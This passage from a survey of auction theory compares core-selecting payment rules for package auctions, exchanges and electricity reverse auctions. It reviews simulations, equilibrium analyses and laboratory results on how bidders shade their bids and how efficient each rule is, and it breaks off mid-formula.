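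The calculation starts from truthful reports. It finds the best percentage for each simulated trader while the others keep their current percentages, then moves each class's percentage halfway towards the average of its members' best ones. It repeats these steps until the percentages settle. Unlike the 2001 simulations, it compares each misreport with other misreports as well as with the truth.

They generated values in three ways. Decay and Uniform adapt standard test distributions for package auctions. Super, which they designed for exchanges, makes items complements by adding up a trader's values for the single items in a bundle and raising the total to a power above one. The table gives the results with three classes of traders, in the order Decay, Uniform, Super. The KL distance and the largest gain are averages over all three.

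| Rule | KL distance from VCG | Largest deviation gain, share of surplus | Average misreport | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.045 | 35% | 0%, 0.1%, 0.2% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Threshold | 0.047 | 10% | 15%, 27%, 11% | 94%, 81%, 90% |
| Large | 0.056 | 21% | 3%, 3%, 67% | 100%, 100%, 79% |
| Two Triangle | 0.074 | 19% | 0.1%, 0.4%, 6% | 100%, 100%, 98% |
| Fractional | 0.074 | 15% | 63%, 82%, 62% | 37%, 63%, 57% |
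| Reverse | 0.125 | 22% | 13%, 66%, 58% | 99%, 77%, 56% |
| No-Discount | 0.637 | 40% | 62%, 81%, 72% | 34%, 50%, 48% |

Each of the first six rules has the same total deviation gain, 59% of the surplus on average, but their efficiency ranges from 37% to 100%, so the total cannot be used to rank them by efficiency. Ranking them by maximum gain works badly, since Threshold has the smallest maximum gain of the six and Small has by far the largest.

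Lubin and Parkes then correlated each measure with the outcome over 54 cases, which combined these six rules with three kinds of market and one, two or three classes of traders. The KL distance had a correlation of −0.38 with efficiency and 0.38 with the amount of misreporting, both statistically significant. The total gain and the largest gain had correlations of −0.17 and 0.02 with efficiency, and neither was significant.

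The KL distance is the best of the predictors tested, but it is a weak one. Its correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 15% of the variation, and the 54 cases are not independent, because each rule appears nine times. The distance also ranks Threshold almost level with Small and well ahead of Two Triangle, although traders misreport far more under Threshold than under either.

The total gain predicts efficiency better when calculated from traders' equilibrium bids instead of truthful ones. The correlation is then −0.65, the strongest of any measure. This does not help a designer choose between rules beforehand, because the designer wants to avoid computing the equilibrium.

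The simulations also measured an efficiency loss that the 2001 work could not. In the Uniform markets, Threshold is 97% efficient when all traders misreport by the same 29%. With three classes of traders that misreport by different percentages, the average misreport is slightly lower, at 27%, but efficiency falls to 81%. This is probably because the unequal misreports change the traders' ranking, so the wrong ones trade.

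### Why the risk of failure matters

Lubin and Parkes explain the difference between Small and Threshold by what a trader loses when a misreport fails, which the deviation gain does not measure. In the 2001 example, the buyer's Vickrey payoff is 11. If the buyer is honest, Small gives it all 11, so it has nothing to gain by misreporting and 11 to lose. Threshold gives an honest buyer nothing, so it has 11 to gain and nothing to lose.

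In their markets, most traders have small Vickrey payoffs and a few have large ones. The Small rule pays the small payoffs in full, so most traders have no incentive to misreport, but it gives nothing to the traders with the largest payoffs. Lubin (2010), in *Combinatorial Markets in Theory and Practice*, calls this perverse, since the traders who add the most to the market would only break even if they reported honestly.

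In simulated exchanges with 10 goods and 10 traders, Lubin looked at the whole distribution of deviation gains instead of its maximum. Under the Small rule, a trader had almost nothing to gain from deviating in about 70% of cases, but in the worst cases it could gain as much as under pay-as-bid. The Threshold rule was best in roughly the worst tenth of cases, and other rules beat it in the rest.

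The same pattern appeared in an auction with one seller, two items and three bidders, where Threshold coincides with the Vickrey-nearest rule. Over 100 simulated auctions, that rule had the smallest deviation gain in the single worst case but did worse than Erdil and Klemperer's reference rule everywhere else. Lubin notes that Erdil and Klemperer had designed the reference rule for this setting. The comparison measures deviations from truthful bids, not equilibrium outcomes, so it does not show which rule is more efficient.

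Lubin also proved that a small KL distance limits the deviation gain. Applied to one bidder's own distribution of expected profit, the result is

expected gain from misreporting ≤ √(KL/2) × the largest possible bid

A distance of 0.045 would allow a gain of up to 15% of the largest possible bid, and Lubin concedes that the constants are too large to be informative. The proof first shows that the gain is at most the average Vickrey payoff minus the average payoff under the rule, then brings in the distance. The sum of this first limit over all traders is the same for every rule that distributes the whole surplus, so it cannot explain why Small beat Threshold. The theorem also limits only the gain, and the example with a bid of 1 for the pair shows how much value can be lost even when the gain is small.

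Lubin and Parkes also tested the measure as a practical guide. They simulated a market operator that starts with No-Discount, observes 100 markets in equilibrium, and then switches to whichever rule scores best on the observed bids. With the KL distance, the operator usually found a good rule quickly. In the Super markets with three classes, however, it switched from Small to Large and never switched back, because Large scored well on the bids that traders made under it.

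### A conflicting calculation

The ranking of Small and Threshold is less certain than these results suggest. An earlier Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Calculation and Analysis of Nash Equilibria of Vickrey-Based Payment Rules* (Krych, 2003), computed equilibria for the same rules in exchanges with five buyers, five sellers and 20 goods. Traders misreported by 23% under Threshold and 46% under Small. Over 2,500 simulated markets, efficiency was 95% under Threshold and 78% under Small. This is the same order as in the 2001 report and the opposite of the later ranking.

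The 2009 paper acknowledges Krych's work but does not explain the difference. The two studies used different markets and calculated best replies differently. Krych looked for the percentage with the highest profit averaged over many markets, which suits a trader that does not know which market it is in. Lubin and Parkes found a best reply for each simulated trader and averaged the replies. An average of many best replies need not be a good reply, and under Small a trader's profit can stay flat over a wide range of misreports, so many replies may be equally good. Because Small has the best KL score, the case for that measure depends heavily on which calculation is right.

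Krych also found that traders overbid by about 10% under Large, hoping to qualify for a full discount. Large was 99% efficient, but some traders must lose money in equilibrium. The 2009 figures for Large do not reflect this overbidding because the calculation did not allow it.

Both studies found that rules with the same total deviation gain can differ greatly in efficiency. In Krych's results, the efficiency of the five rules with the same total ranges from 78% to 99%. The total may still matter, because No-Discount has a much larger total than the others, 159% of the surplus in the 2009 markets, and was the least efficient rule in Krych's study and among the least efficient in the other. In an auction with one seller, a designer can lower the total by choosing minimum-revenue payments, but studying an exchange that always spends its whole surplus cannot show whether this improves efficiency.

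### Other definitions of approximate truthfulness

Schummer measures the gain from misreporting in goods rather than money. A rule divides fixed amounts of two goods between two people based on their reported preferences. The rule is almost strategyproof if no misreport ever gains a person more than the equivalent of a small extra amount of one of the goods. If no gain is allowed, an efficient rule must always give everything to the same person. If gains worth a tiny amount of the first good are allowed, that person must still get almost all of it, but the division of the second good can vary widely with the reports. The range of this variation does not shrink to zero as the allowed gain does.

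Such a rule is efficient for the reported preferences. It is therefore fully efficient if people ignore small gains from misreporting, as Schummer assumes, but the definition does not guarantee efficiency otherwise. Mennle and Seuken (2015), in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms*, rely on the same premise for voting and school places. They calculate how much of another goal a designer can achieve at each permitted level of manipulability, judging the result by reported preferences.

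Azevedo and Budish (2011), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, ask instead whether the incentive to misreport disappears as a market grows. Their condition requires truth to be the best report in the limit for a participant who regards the others' reports as independent draws from a distribution. This must hold for any distribution that gives every type of participant a positive chance of appearing. The condition is weaker than a limit on the deviation gain. In a uniform-price auction of many identical units, where every winner pays the same market-clearing price, there are cases in which a single bidder moves the price a great deal, however large the market. These cases become rare as the market grows, so the uniform-price auction passes. Pay-as-bid fails because bidders can save money by bidding below their true values, however many others there are.

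Their evidence on efficiency comes from comparing real mechanisms. Researchers have documented misreporting that harmed efficiency or fairness in several mechanisms that fail the test, including pay-as-bid auctions and a method Boston formerly used to assign pupils to schools. The Wharton business school later adopted a course allocation method that passes the test, although it is not exactly strategyproof, and the school's administrators did not object to the remaining incentives to misreport. The criterion gives no bound on the loss in a market of a given size. It ensures that telling the truth is nearly optimal in a large market, but reports far from the truth may be nearly as good.

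Spectrum auctions are rarely large in this sense, because only a few national operators compete and each affects the price the others pay. To learn whether a payment rule leads such bidders to an efficient allocation, economists have to work out how they would bid in equilibrium when each knows only its own values.

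## Equilibrium bidding under core payments, 2010-2026

Bayes-Nash equilibria of package auctions are hard to find because bidders differ in size and each can bid on many packages. Economists therefore started with two items and three bidders, the smallest auction in which VCG payments can fall outside the core.

### How small bidders free-ride

In the local-global model, a seller offers items A and B. Local bidder 1 wants only A, local bidder 2 wants only B, and a global bidder wants only the pair. In the standard version, the three values are independent and uniformly distributed, between 0 and 1 for each local bidder and between 0 and 2 for the global bidder. If everyone bid truthfully, the global bidder would win half the time and the local bidders would win the other half.

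The local bidders need each other to beat the global bidder, but each wants the other to pay. In an extreme case from Baranov's *Essays on Package Auctions* (2011), the global bidder bids 5 and the locals bid 0 and 6. The locals win, and the one that bid 0 gets its item free. Package bids create this problem but remove the global bidder's risk of winning only one item. Baranov computed equilibria of pay-as-bid auctions with and without package bids and found that package bids raise efficiency when that risk is large but can lower it otherwise.

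Under the Vickrey-nearest rule, the local bidders split equally whatever part of the global bid their VCG payments don't cover. In equilibrium, the global bidder bids truthfully, because if it wins it pays the sum of the local bids, which it cannot influence. Suppose local bidder 1, with value v₁, raises its bid b₁ by a small amount ε while the other local bidder bids b₂.

- If the global value lies between b₁ + b₂ and b₁ + b₂ + ε, which has probability ε/2, the increase makes the locals win. They only just win, so each pays its full bid, and bidder 1 earns v₁ − b₁.
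- If the global value lies between b₁ and b₁ + b₂, which has probability b₂/2, the locals would have won anyway, and the increase costs bidder 1 ε/2. The higher bid lowers bidder 2's VCG payment by ε, so the amount left to split grows by ε.
- If the global value is below b₁, bidder 2's VCG payment is already zero, and the increase changes nothing.

At the best bid, the average gain equals the average cost. Writing E(b₂) for the average of the other local's bid, this means

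(v₁ − b₁)/2 = E(b₂)/4, so b₁ = v₁ − E(b₂)/2

A local bidder therefore lowers its bid by half of what it expects the other to bid, or bids zero if its value is smaller than that. Let α be this reduction. If both locals behave this way, the average bid is (1 − α)²/2, so α = (1 − α)²/4. The solution, which Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, derive in this way, is

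b(v) = max(0, v − α), with α = 3 − 2√2 ≈ 0.17

A local bidder with a value of 0.5 bids about 0.33. One with a value below 0.17 bids nothing and hopes that the other local bidder alone will beat the global bidder. The average local bid is 0.34, compared with an average value of 0.5.

### What the shading costs

Suppose the locals each value their item at 0.5 and the global bidder values the pair at 0.8. The locals bid 0.66 between them, so the global bidder wins, although the items are worth 1 to the locals. This error occurs whenever the global value falls between the locals' total bid and their total value, which is about 16% of the time. The loss is at most the locals' combined shading of 0.34. Goeree and Lien find that the auction achieves 98% of the value under VCG.

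Revenue falls further, to 91% of VCG revenue. In this model, revenue under every minimum-revenue rule is the smaller of the global bid and the locals' total bid. With truthful bids, revenue would average 0.71, compared with 0.58 under VCG. When the locals shade their bids, the average drops to 0.53.

Goeree and Lien also measure how far outcomes lie from the core for the true values. Their distance is the square root of the sum of squared shortfalls, where a group's shortfall is how much less it earns than it could by trading on its own. On average, this distance is 26% larger under the Vickrey-nearest rule than under VCG. In the example, the global bidder pays 0.66, while the seller and the locals could have created 1 together, a shortfall of 0.34. VCG would have sold the items to the locals for 0.3 each. The seller and the global bidder would have received 0.6 but could have created 0.8,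 a shortfall of 0.2. A rule that puts payments in the core of the bids can therefore leave the outcome further from the true core than VCG does.

### No auction reaches the true core

Another payment rule might reduce the shading, but none can remove it and still give core outcomes. Goeree and Lien prove that if an auction's equilibrium outcome always lies in the core for the true values, the seller and every bidder must get what they would get under VCG. If the VCG outcome can lie outside the core, no such auction exists. In that case, truthful bidding cannot be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of a core-selecting auction, because truthful bids would put the outcome in the true core.

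The proof compares each bidder's profit with its Vickrey payoff. For any set of values, the profit cannot be higher, because the Vickrey payoff is the most a bidder can get in the core. The two must also be equal on average over the other bidders' values, because core outcomes are efficient, and two efficient auctions give a bidder the same expected profit if they give the same profit to a bidder with a value of zero. The profit must therefore equal the Vickrey payoff with probability one.

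The 1979 uniqueness result on VCG required truth to be a dominant strategy, but weakening this requirement to Bayes-Nash gains the designer nothing if the outcome has to be in the true core. The proof of this second result needs only the core inequalities for the full set of players, for everyone except one bidder, and for each bidder alone, so dropping the inequalities for other groups would not help.

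Goeree and Lien's result also rules out market-clearing prices in some auctions of substitutes. Suppose two bidders compete for four identical licences, and each values its first at about 10, its second at 8, its third at 6 and its fourth at 4. The efficient allocation gives each bidder two. Under VCG each pays 10, or 5 a licence, because its rival loses a third licence worth 6 and a fourth worth 4. But both bidders would want a third licence at any price below 6, so a market-clearing price must be at least 6, which leaves them with less than their Vickrey payoffs. No auction can therefore produce market-clearing prices in equilibrium for all possible values. Rostek and Yoder (2015), in *Core Selection in Auctions and Exchanges*, find that core selection can fail for divisible goods, even with a single good.

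Supporters of core-selecting auctions have an answer to the theorem. According to *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, Day and Milgrom argue that an auctioneer wants the outcome to be in the core with respect to the submitted bids. This answers complaints based on the bids, but Goeree and Lien are concerned with what happens afterwards. A seller who understands the equilibrium can infer a value of 0.5 from a local bid of 0.33. In the example, the seller would then know that it had turned away buyers to whom the items were worth 1, and would be tempted to reopen the sale.

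The theorem assumes that bidders' values are independent and can be as low as zero. Prasad and colleagues show that an auctioneer who knows tighter limits on the values can sometimes avoid the theorem's conclusion. The independence assumption became the main point of dispute.

### When the local bidders' values move together

*Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel and Baranov, 2010) introduced positive correlation between the local bidders' values into the local-global model. Such correlation would arise, for example, if the local bidders were two firms planning to use the same technology in different regions. In the model, the two local values are identical with probability γ and independent otherwise, and a local bidder doesn't know which case it is in. The global bidder's value is independent of both local values.

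They compared VCG with several payment rules. When the local bidders bid 6 and 8 and the global bidder bids 10, the rules charge the local bidders as follows.

| Rule | Payments by the locals | How the rule sets them |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 2 and 4 | Loss that each inflicts on the others |
| Vickrey-nearest | 4 and 6 | VCG payments plus equal shares of the missing 4 |
| Proxy auction | 5 and 5 | Equal payments, unless a bid is too low |
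| Proportional | 4.29 and 5.71 | Bids scaled down by the same percentage |
| Nearest-bid | 4 and 6 | Bids less equal shares of the surplus 4 |
| Pay-as-bid | 6 and 8 | Full bids |

In this example, the proxy auction acts as a reference rule of the kind Erdil and Klemperer proposed, and each local's reference payment is half the global bid. The nearest-bid and Vickrey-nearest rules give the same payments here unless one local bids more than the global bidder.

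With independent values, the rules lead the locals to shade in very different ways.

| Local bidder's value | Bid, proxy auction | Bid, Vickrey-nearest | Bid, nearest-bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Under the proxy rule, a local bidder with a high value is nearly truthful because it expects to make the higher of the two local bids, in which case its own bid does not affect what it pays. A local bidder with a low value often pays its full bid, as under pay-as-bid, so it shades heavily and bids nothing if its value v is below 0.37. Above that value, the equilibrium bid is 1 + ln v. Under the nearest-bid rule, a local bidder with a low value often pays little or nothing, so it bids more than zero, but one with a high value shades by almost a third.

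Correlation between the locals' values changes these incentives. When the values are always identical, a local bidder under the proxy rule expects the other to make the same bid, so it cannot rely on the other to bid more. Truthful bidding is then an equilibrium, and the outcome is efficient and in the true core, which Goeree and Lien's theorem rules out when values are independent. Under the Vickrey-nearest rule, the locals bid two-thirds of their values. Compared with the independent case, low-value bidders shade less because they no longer expect the other local to bid high, while high-value bidders shade more.

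The table gives average revenue and how often the items go to the side that values them more. The second figure is stricter than Goeree and Lien's share of value because it counts every misallocation equally, however little value is lost.

| Rule | Independent values (γ = 0) | γ = 0.5 | Identical values (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.583, 100% | 0.542, 100% | 0.500, 100% |
| Proxy auction | 0.536, 87% | 0.585, 93% | 0.667, 100% |
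| Vickrey-nearest | 0.533, 84% | 0.520, 84% | 0.519, 83% |
| Nearest-bid | 0.500, 81% | 0.452, 77% | 0.417, 75% |
| Pay-as-bid | 0.547, 88% | 0.541, 90% | 0.541, 90% |

The proportional rule has the same equilibrium, and so the same results, as the Vickrey-nearest rule. Baranov's numerical method supplied the pay-as-bid figures.

When local bidders' values are independent, Ausubel and Baranov agree with Goeree and Lien that VCG yields more revenue and is more efficient. When those values are identical, the proxy rule collects a third more revenue than VCG with no loss of efficiency. VCG revenue falls as correlation rises because both local bidders have high values more often, which makes VCG payments small. Ausubel and Baranov conclude that regulators may have good reasons to prefer a core-selecting auction, since spectrum bidders' values are probably correlated.

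The results support the proxy rule much more strongly than the Vickrey-nearest rule, which regulators had adopted. Correlation does not make the Vickrey-nearest rule more efficient, and it raises that rule's revenue above VCG's only when γ is high. The proxy result also depends on which equilibrium the bidders reach. When the two locals have identical values, there is another equilibrium in which one bids truthfully and the other bids zero. The items then go to the side that values them more only 75% of the time, and revenue falls to 0.42.

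The comparison also depends on how strong the locals are. Ausubel and Baranov replaced the uniform distribution with one that makes high local values more likely, so that the locals should win two-thirds of the time. The proxy and Vickrey-nearest rules then collected more than VCG at every level of correlation. When the locals should win only a third of the time, VCG's revenue advantage over the core-selecting rules grew. Adding a third item and a third local bidder made free-riding worse under the proportional rule, the only one they could solve in closed form for every degree of correlation. Adding rivals for the same item reduced free-riding, because a local bidder that bids zero then loses to its rival.

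VCG's perfect efficiency in the table assumes that no bidder uses false names. Ausubel and Baranov note that when two global bidders compete for the pair and a global bidder can enter as two local bidders, truthful bidding is no longer an equilibrium under VCG. Any bidder-optimal core-selecting auction still has a truthful and efficient equilibrium in that case.

### The same sum of deviation gains, different efficiency

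The local-global model can be used to test whether the sum of deviation gains predicts efficiency. When bids are truthful, the sum equals the auction's revenue minus VCG revenue. With independent values, it averages 0.125 under every minimum-revenue rule, the lowest the core allows, and 0.71 under pay-as-bid. The proxy, Vickrey-nearest and nearest-bid rules therefore have the same sum, but they choose the efficient allocation 87%, 84% and 81% of the time, respectively. With identical values, all three have a sum of 0.167, but the rates are 100%, 83% and 75%.

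Pay-as-bid's sum of deviation gains is more than five times the smallest, yet it picks the right side more often than the Vickrey-nearest rule at all three levels of correlation in the table. A smaller sum of deviation gains therefore does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Pay-as-bid does not necessarily achieve more of the possible value, though, because its mistakes might each lose more.

Ausubel and Baranov's results fit the predictions from marginal incentives better, though still imperfectly. Erdil and Klemperer had argued that reference rules reduce the incentive for small amounts of shading, and the proxy rule does beat the Vickrey-nearest rule in every case in the table. But the marginal incentive is measured at truthful bids, so it does not predict that a local bidder with a low value will bid zero.

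### Bidding above one's value

These equilibria assume that each bidder bids only on the package it wants. Goeree and Lien adopt the assumption for simplicity, and Ausubel and Baranov say it is without loss of generality in their model. It matters, though, because a bidder can raise its rival's payment by bidding on a package it does not want.

With local bids of 6 and 8 and a global bid of 10, the Vickrey-nearest rule charges the locals 4 and 6. Suppose local bidder 1 also bids 12 for the pair, although the second item is worth nothing to it. The locals still win, since their separate bids total 14. But bidder 1 now appears to value the second item at 6, so local bidder 2's VCG payment rises from 4 to 6. The amount left for the locals to split falls from 4 to 2, and they pay 3 and 7. Bidder 1 saves 1 without shading its bid. Perschak (2015), in *Overbidding Strategies in Combinatorial Auctions*,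 describes this incentive as a general feature of minimum-revenue rules.

The tactic is risky. If bidder 2 had bid 5 instead of 8, bidder 1 would have won the pair and paid 10 for something it values at 6.

Ott and Beck looked for Bayes-Nash equilibria without restricting bids. In a simple setting with independent private values, they found equilibria of certain minimum-revenue auctions that combine shading with overbidding. These are more efficient on average than the equilibria that earlier studies found by restricting bids, and they raise more revenue than VCG. In a second setting, at least one bidder overbids in every equilibrium in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. In these equilibria, nobody shades a winning bid or free-rides, and the allocation is efficient and in the true core.

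The revenue result reverses one of Goeree and Lien's comparisons, so part of the case against core-selecting auctions depended on a restriction that real auctions do not impose. The second setting does not contradict their theorem, which covers only the kind of values it assumes, or show that overbidding helps in general. According to *Essays on core-selecting auctions*, VCG and all bidder-optimal core-selecting auctions have the same equilibrium outcomes under full information, and many of these are inefficient.

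### Searching for better rules by computer

Deriving equilibria by hand works only for a few rules in very small auctions. In *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, Bünz, Lubin and Seuken instead computed approximate equilibria for 366 rules. Every rule picks, among the minimum-revenue core payments, those that minimise

sum over winners of (pᵢ − rᵢ)² / wᵢᵃ

where pᵢ is winner i's payment, rᵢ is a reference payment, wᵢ is a weight and the exponent a makes the weights count for more or less. A winner with a small weight pays an amount close to its reference. The Vickrey-nearest rule uses the VCG payments as references and gives all winners equal weights. The search combined six reference points, eleven kinds of weight and six exponents.

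Some reference points and weights come from the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory that assigns each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the players might join the group. Others come from the bids, the VCG payments or the Vickrey payoffs, and the simplest reference point is zero.

The program searched for strategies from which no bidder could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. In the local-global model, the limit was 0.1% of a bidder's highest possible value. Bünz and his co-authors ran all 366 rules in 29 versions of the model, which differed in the shape of the value distributions, the relative strength of the two sides, and the correlation between the locals or between a local and the global bidder. They measured incentives by how far equilibrium bids lie from true values, rather than by the gains from deviating when everyone else is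 truthful.

For independent, uniform values, the program computed an efficiency of 98.03% and revenue of 91.30% of VCG for the Vickrey-nearest rule, in line with Goeree and Lien's results. The best rule in this setting improved efficiency by only 0.29%, but gains were larger in other settings. In one with skewed distributions and correlated local bidders, efficiency rose by 3.99%, from 95% to nearly 99%, and bids moved 47% closer to truthful bidding.

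The best rule on average over the 29 versions used zero as the reference and the square root of the Vickrey payoff as the weight. Compared with the Vickrey-nearest rule, it raised efficiency by 0.92% and revenue by 6.57%, and it brought bids 17% closer to true values. Seven rules, all using Shapley payments as the reference, beat the Vickrey-nearest rule on all three measures in every version.

Bünz, Lubin and Seuken then tried seven of the leading rules in a larger auction with eight items and six bidders. Four local bidders each want either of two overlapping pairs of items, and two global bidders each want either of two sets of four items. Computing a single equilibrium took about five days on a cluster, so they left out the Shapley rules, whose payments take too long to compute in larger auctions. For the core rules, they accepted approximate equilibria in which a bidder could gain up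 to 0.5% of its highest value by deviating. With uniform values, the Vickrey-nearest rule was 99.7% efficient and collected 108% of VCG revenue, so there was little left to improve. With skewed local values, the choice of rule mattered much more.

| Rule, larger auction with skewed values | Efficiency | Distance of bids from the truth | Revenue, share of VCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reference, equal weights | 99.1% | 36% smaller | 143% |
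| Vickrey-nearest | 97.1% | (baseline) | 137% |
| Vickrey-nearest, weighted by reserve prices | 97.1% | about the same | 137% |
| VCG reference, strongly weighted by bids | 94.4% | 42% larger | 127% |
| Pay-as-bid | 94.5% | 79% larger | 120% |

The first four rules always choose minimum-revenue payments, so for any given bids they have the same sum of deviation gains, the smallest that the core allows. The best of them loses under 1% of the possible value. The worst loses almost 6%, about as much as pay-as-bid, even though pay-as-bid has a much larger sum. A rule with the smallest sum was therefore not necessarily the most efficient, or even reliably better than pay-as-bid. Pay-as-bid was the only core rule with a larger sum in the search, so the results do not show whether another such rule would lose even less value.

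The fourth rule in the table differs from the Vickrey-nearest rule only in its weights. The third resembles the rule Canada used in its 2019 auction of the 600 MHz band, where each bidder's weight depended on the reserve prices of the items it won. Weighting by reserve prices made almost no difference in the computed equilibrium, but the test used the same reserve price for every item, and more varied prices might have more effect.

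All the leading rules that Bünz, Lubin and Seuken examined in detail are more favorable to high-value bidders than the Vickrey-nearest rule is. High-value bidders shade less under these rules than under Vickrey-nearest, and low-value bidders shade more. In the local-global model, the winning side usually includes a high-value local bidder, so shading by that bidder is more likely to make the locals lose when they should win. Under the worst rules, low-value bidders are almost truthful and high-value bidders shade a great deal.

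This reverses the 2009 finding for exchanges, where the Small rule, which favours traders with small Vickrey payoffs, performed well. Bünz, Lubin and Seuken suggest that structural differences between the two kinds of market explain the reversal. A rule that works well in exchanges may therefore work poorly in auctions with one seller, even if the gains from deviating look similar. Favouring high-value bidders may also seem unfair to some participants, and Bünz, Lubin and Seuken's measure of a good rule does not account for fairness.

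The zero-reference rule with equal weights is the simplest of the leading rules, and in the local-global model it produces the same payments as the proxy auction. Day and Cramton studied it in 2012, but only with truthful bids. In the larger auction, it also reduced overbidding by global bidders with low values. Bidders there could still bid only on packages that interested them, so the equilibria exclude tactics like the bid of 12 for an unwanted second item.

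Computing full equilibria is too slow for a designer who wants to test many payment rules in a realistic auction. Lubin's *Games and Meta-Games* proposes a simpler model for exchanges, in which the designer first chooses a payment rule and the participants then choose how much to misreport. The participants reason about the distribution of their own possible payoffs instead of every bidder's values for every package. This makes the problem small enough for a computer to find a rule directly, even one that no simple formula describes.

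### Laboratory auctions

Laboratory experiments can check whether people bid as these equilibria predict. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* cites a 2018 experiment by the economist Marszalec, in which participants bid in a local-global auction under either VCG or one of three core-selecting rules (pay-as-bid, Vickrey-nearest and a reference rule).

VCG was the least efficient of the four payment rules, although in theory it should have been the most efficient. Bünz, Lubin and Seuken mention attempted collusion among bidders as a possible reason. Pay-as-bid raised the most revenue and was about as efficient as the Vickrey-nearest and reference rules, although its deviation gains are far larger.

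The participants did not follow the predicted strategies under any of the rules. They often bid above their values and avoided extreme bids, such as the zero bids predicted for local bidders with low values. They did not bid truthfully under the core-selecting rules either, contrary to the argument that bidders will do so when they gain little from misreporting. If only one participant had switched to the equilibrium strategy, that participant would have earned more, so the effort of working out a good strategy may have mattered, but it did not lead people to bid truthfully. The trained students in Cramton's tests for Ofcom, by contrast, typically bid their full values.

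In another set of laboratory auctions under private information, VCG and core-selecting rules produced efficient allocations about equally often. The core-selecting auctions raised more revenue and gave outcomes in the core more often, even with independent values, where the theory predicts the opposite. Participants shaded or overbid as the payment rule encouraged, but by less than in equilibrium. Core-selecting auctions therefore avoid part of the loss that Goeree and Lien calculated, and VCG does not have the full advantage that truthful bidding would give it.

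## Electricity auctions: the same rule for buying power, 2017-2020

Economists designed core payments for sellers with a fixed list of items, such as spectrum licences. From 2017, researchers at ETH Zürich adapted them to reverse auctions in which a grid operator buys electricity from generators. In *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2018), Karaca, Sessa and colleagues looked for payments that groups of generators could not exploit. Karaca and Kamgarpour compared such payments with the prices that electricity markets already use. Karaca's doctoral dissertation, *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020), brought the two lines of work together.

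### How a grid operator buys power

Electricity is expensive to store, so supply on a grid has to match demand at every moment. The grid operator buys energy for particular places and times. It also buys reserves, the capacity that plants keep ready for sudden shortfalls or surpluses.

Each generator submits a bid function, which gives the payment it asks for each quantity it could supply. The payment for supplying nothing is zero. The quantity can be any number of megawatts (MW), and the function can jump. For example, a generator with a start-up cost might ask 5,000 for its first MW and 20 for each one after that.

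The operator then chooses the purchases that minimise

total of the accepted bids + expected cost of later purchases

The later purchases are called the second stage. In Switzerland, for example, the operator buys some reserves in a weekly auction and can buy more in daily ones, so its weekly choice must account for likely daily prices. The purchases must also respect limits that spectrum auctions do not have. Power spreads through a network according to physical laws, and no line may carry more than its capacity. In the Swiss reserve market, the probability of a shortage must stay below 0.2%.

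Engineers call the solution the least-cost dispatch. It is efficient if generators bid their true costs, so the question is whether the payments give them a reason to.

### The usual payment rules

Several European balancing markets use pay-as-bid pricing. A generator that bids its true cost there makes no profit, so every generator adds a margin. The operator then chooses the cheapest combination of inflated bids, which may not be the combination of plants with the lowest true costs. Generators also have to spend money working out how much to add.

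Locational marginal pricing (LMP), common in the United States, pays every generator at a network node the same price per unit of power. The dispatch calculation produces this price, which is the amount by which total cost would rise if demand at the node rose by one unit. A generator that treats the price as fixed does best by bidding its true cost, but a large generator can move the price.

Suppose demand is 50 MW. Plant A can supply up to 60 MW at a cost of 10 per MW, and plant B can supply up to 100 MW at 30 per MW. If both bid truthfully, A supplies everything at a price of 10 and only covers its cost. If A offers just 49 MW, B has to supply the last MW and the price rises to 30. A then makes a profit of 49 × 20 = 980, and the operator's bill goes from 500 to 1,500. Karaca and Kamgarpour cite a study of California's wholesale market in the summer of 2000 as evidence that generators have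 raised LMP payments substantially this way.

LMP also depends on convexity. Costs are convex if each further unit costs at least as much as the one before, so a start-up cost makes them non-convex. The exact equations for alternating current are not convex either, so markets usually replace them with a linear approximation. Without convexity, there may be no price per unit at which the generators want to sell exactly what the operator wants to buy.

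VCG avoids both problems. In a reverse auction, it pays each winner its bid plus the amount by which the operator's cost would rise without that winner. Xu and Low (2015), in *An Efficient and Incentive Compatible Mechanism for Wholesale Electricity Markets*, proposed it because it makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy and the dispatch minimises true cost. But groups of bidders can exploit it, as they can in package auctions. Karaca and Kamgarpour think electricity markets are especially exposed to this because the same generators meet in similar auctions day after day.

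### The core in terms of cost

Let J(all) be the operator's lowest cost of meeting its needs when it considers every bid, and let J(without K) be the lowest cost when it ignores the bids of a group K. The operator's payoff is the negative of what it spends. A winner's profit, measured by its bid, is its payment minus the amount it asked for.

A set of payments is in the core if no winner receives less than its bid and, for every group K of winners,

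total profit of K ≤ J(without K) − J(all)

If the inequality failed, the operator could drop K, leave everyone else with the same profits as before, and still spend less. For a single winner, the right-hand side is its VCG payoff, so no core payment exceeds the VCG payment. Groups that include losing bidders add no further conditions, and Karaca and colleagues use this fact to shorten the list of inequalities.

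In the main example, an operator needs 800 MW. Bidder 1 asks 100 for 400 MW, bidder 2 asks 400 for 400 MW, and bidder 3 asks 600 for 800 MW. The operator buys from bidders 1 and 2, whose bids total 500. If either were absent, it would have to buy from bidder 3 for 600, so each has a Vickrey payoff of 100. VCG therefore pays them 200 and 500, a total of 700, although bidder 3 offered the same power for 600.

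If neither of them took part, the cost would also be 600, so in the core their joint profit is at most 100 and they are paid at most 600 in total. The core is a triangle, as in the auction of two items, with corners at payments of (100, 400), (200, 400) and (100, 500). Pay-as-bid gives (100, 400), and the payments with the highest total lie on the edge between the other two corners.

The maximum payment core-selecting (MPCS) rule picks a point on that edge. It maximises

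sum over bidders of uᵢ − ε × (uᵢ − Dᵢ)²

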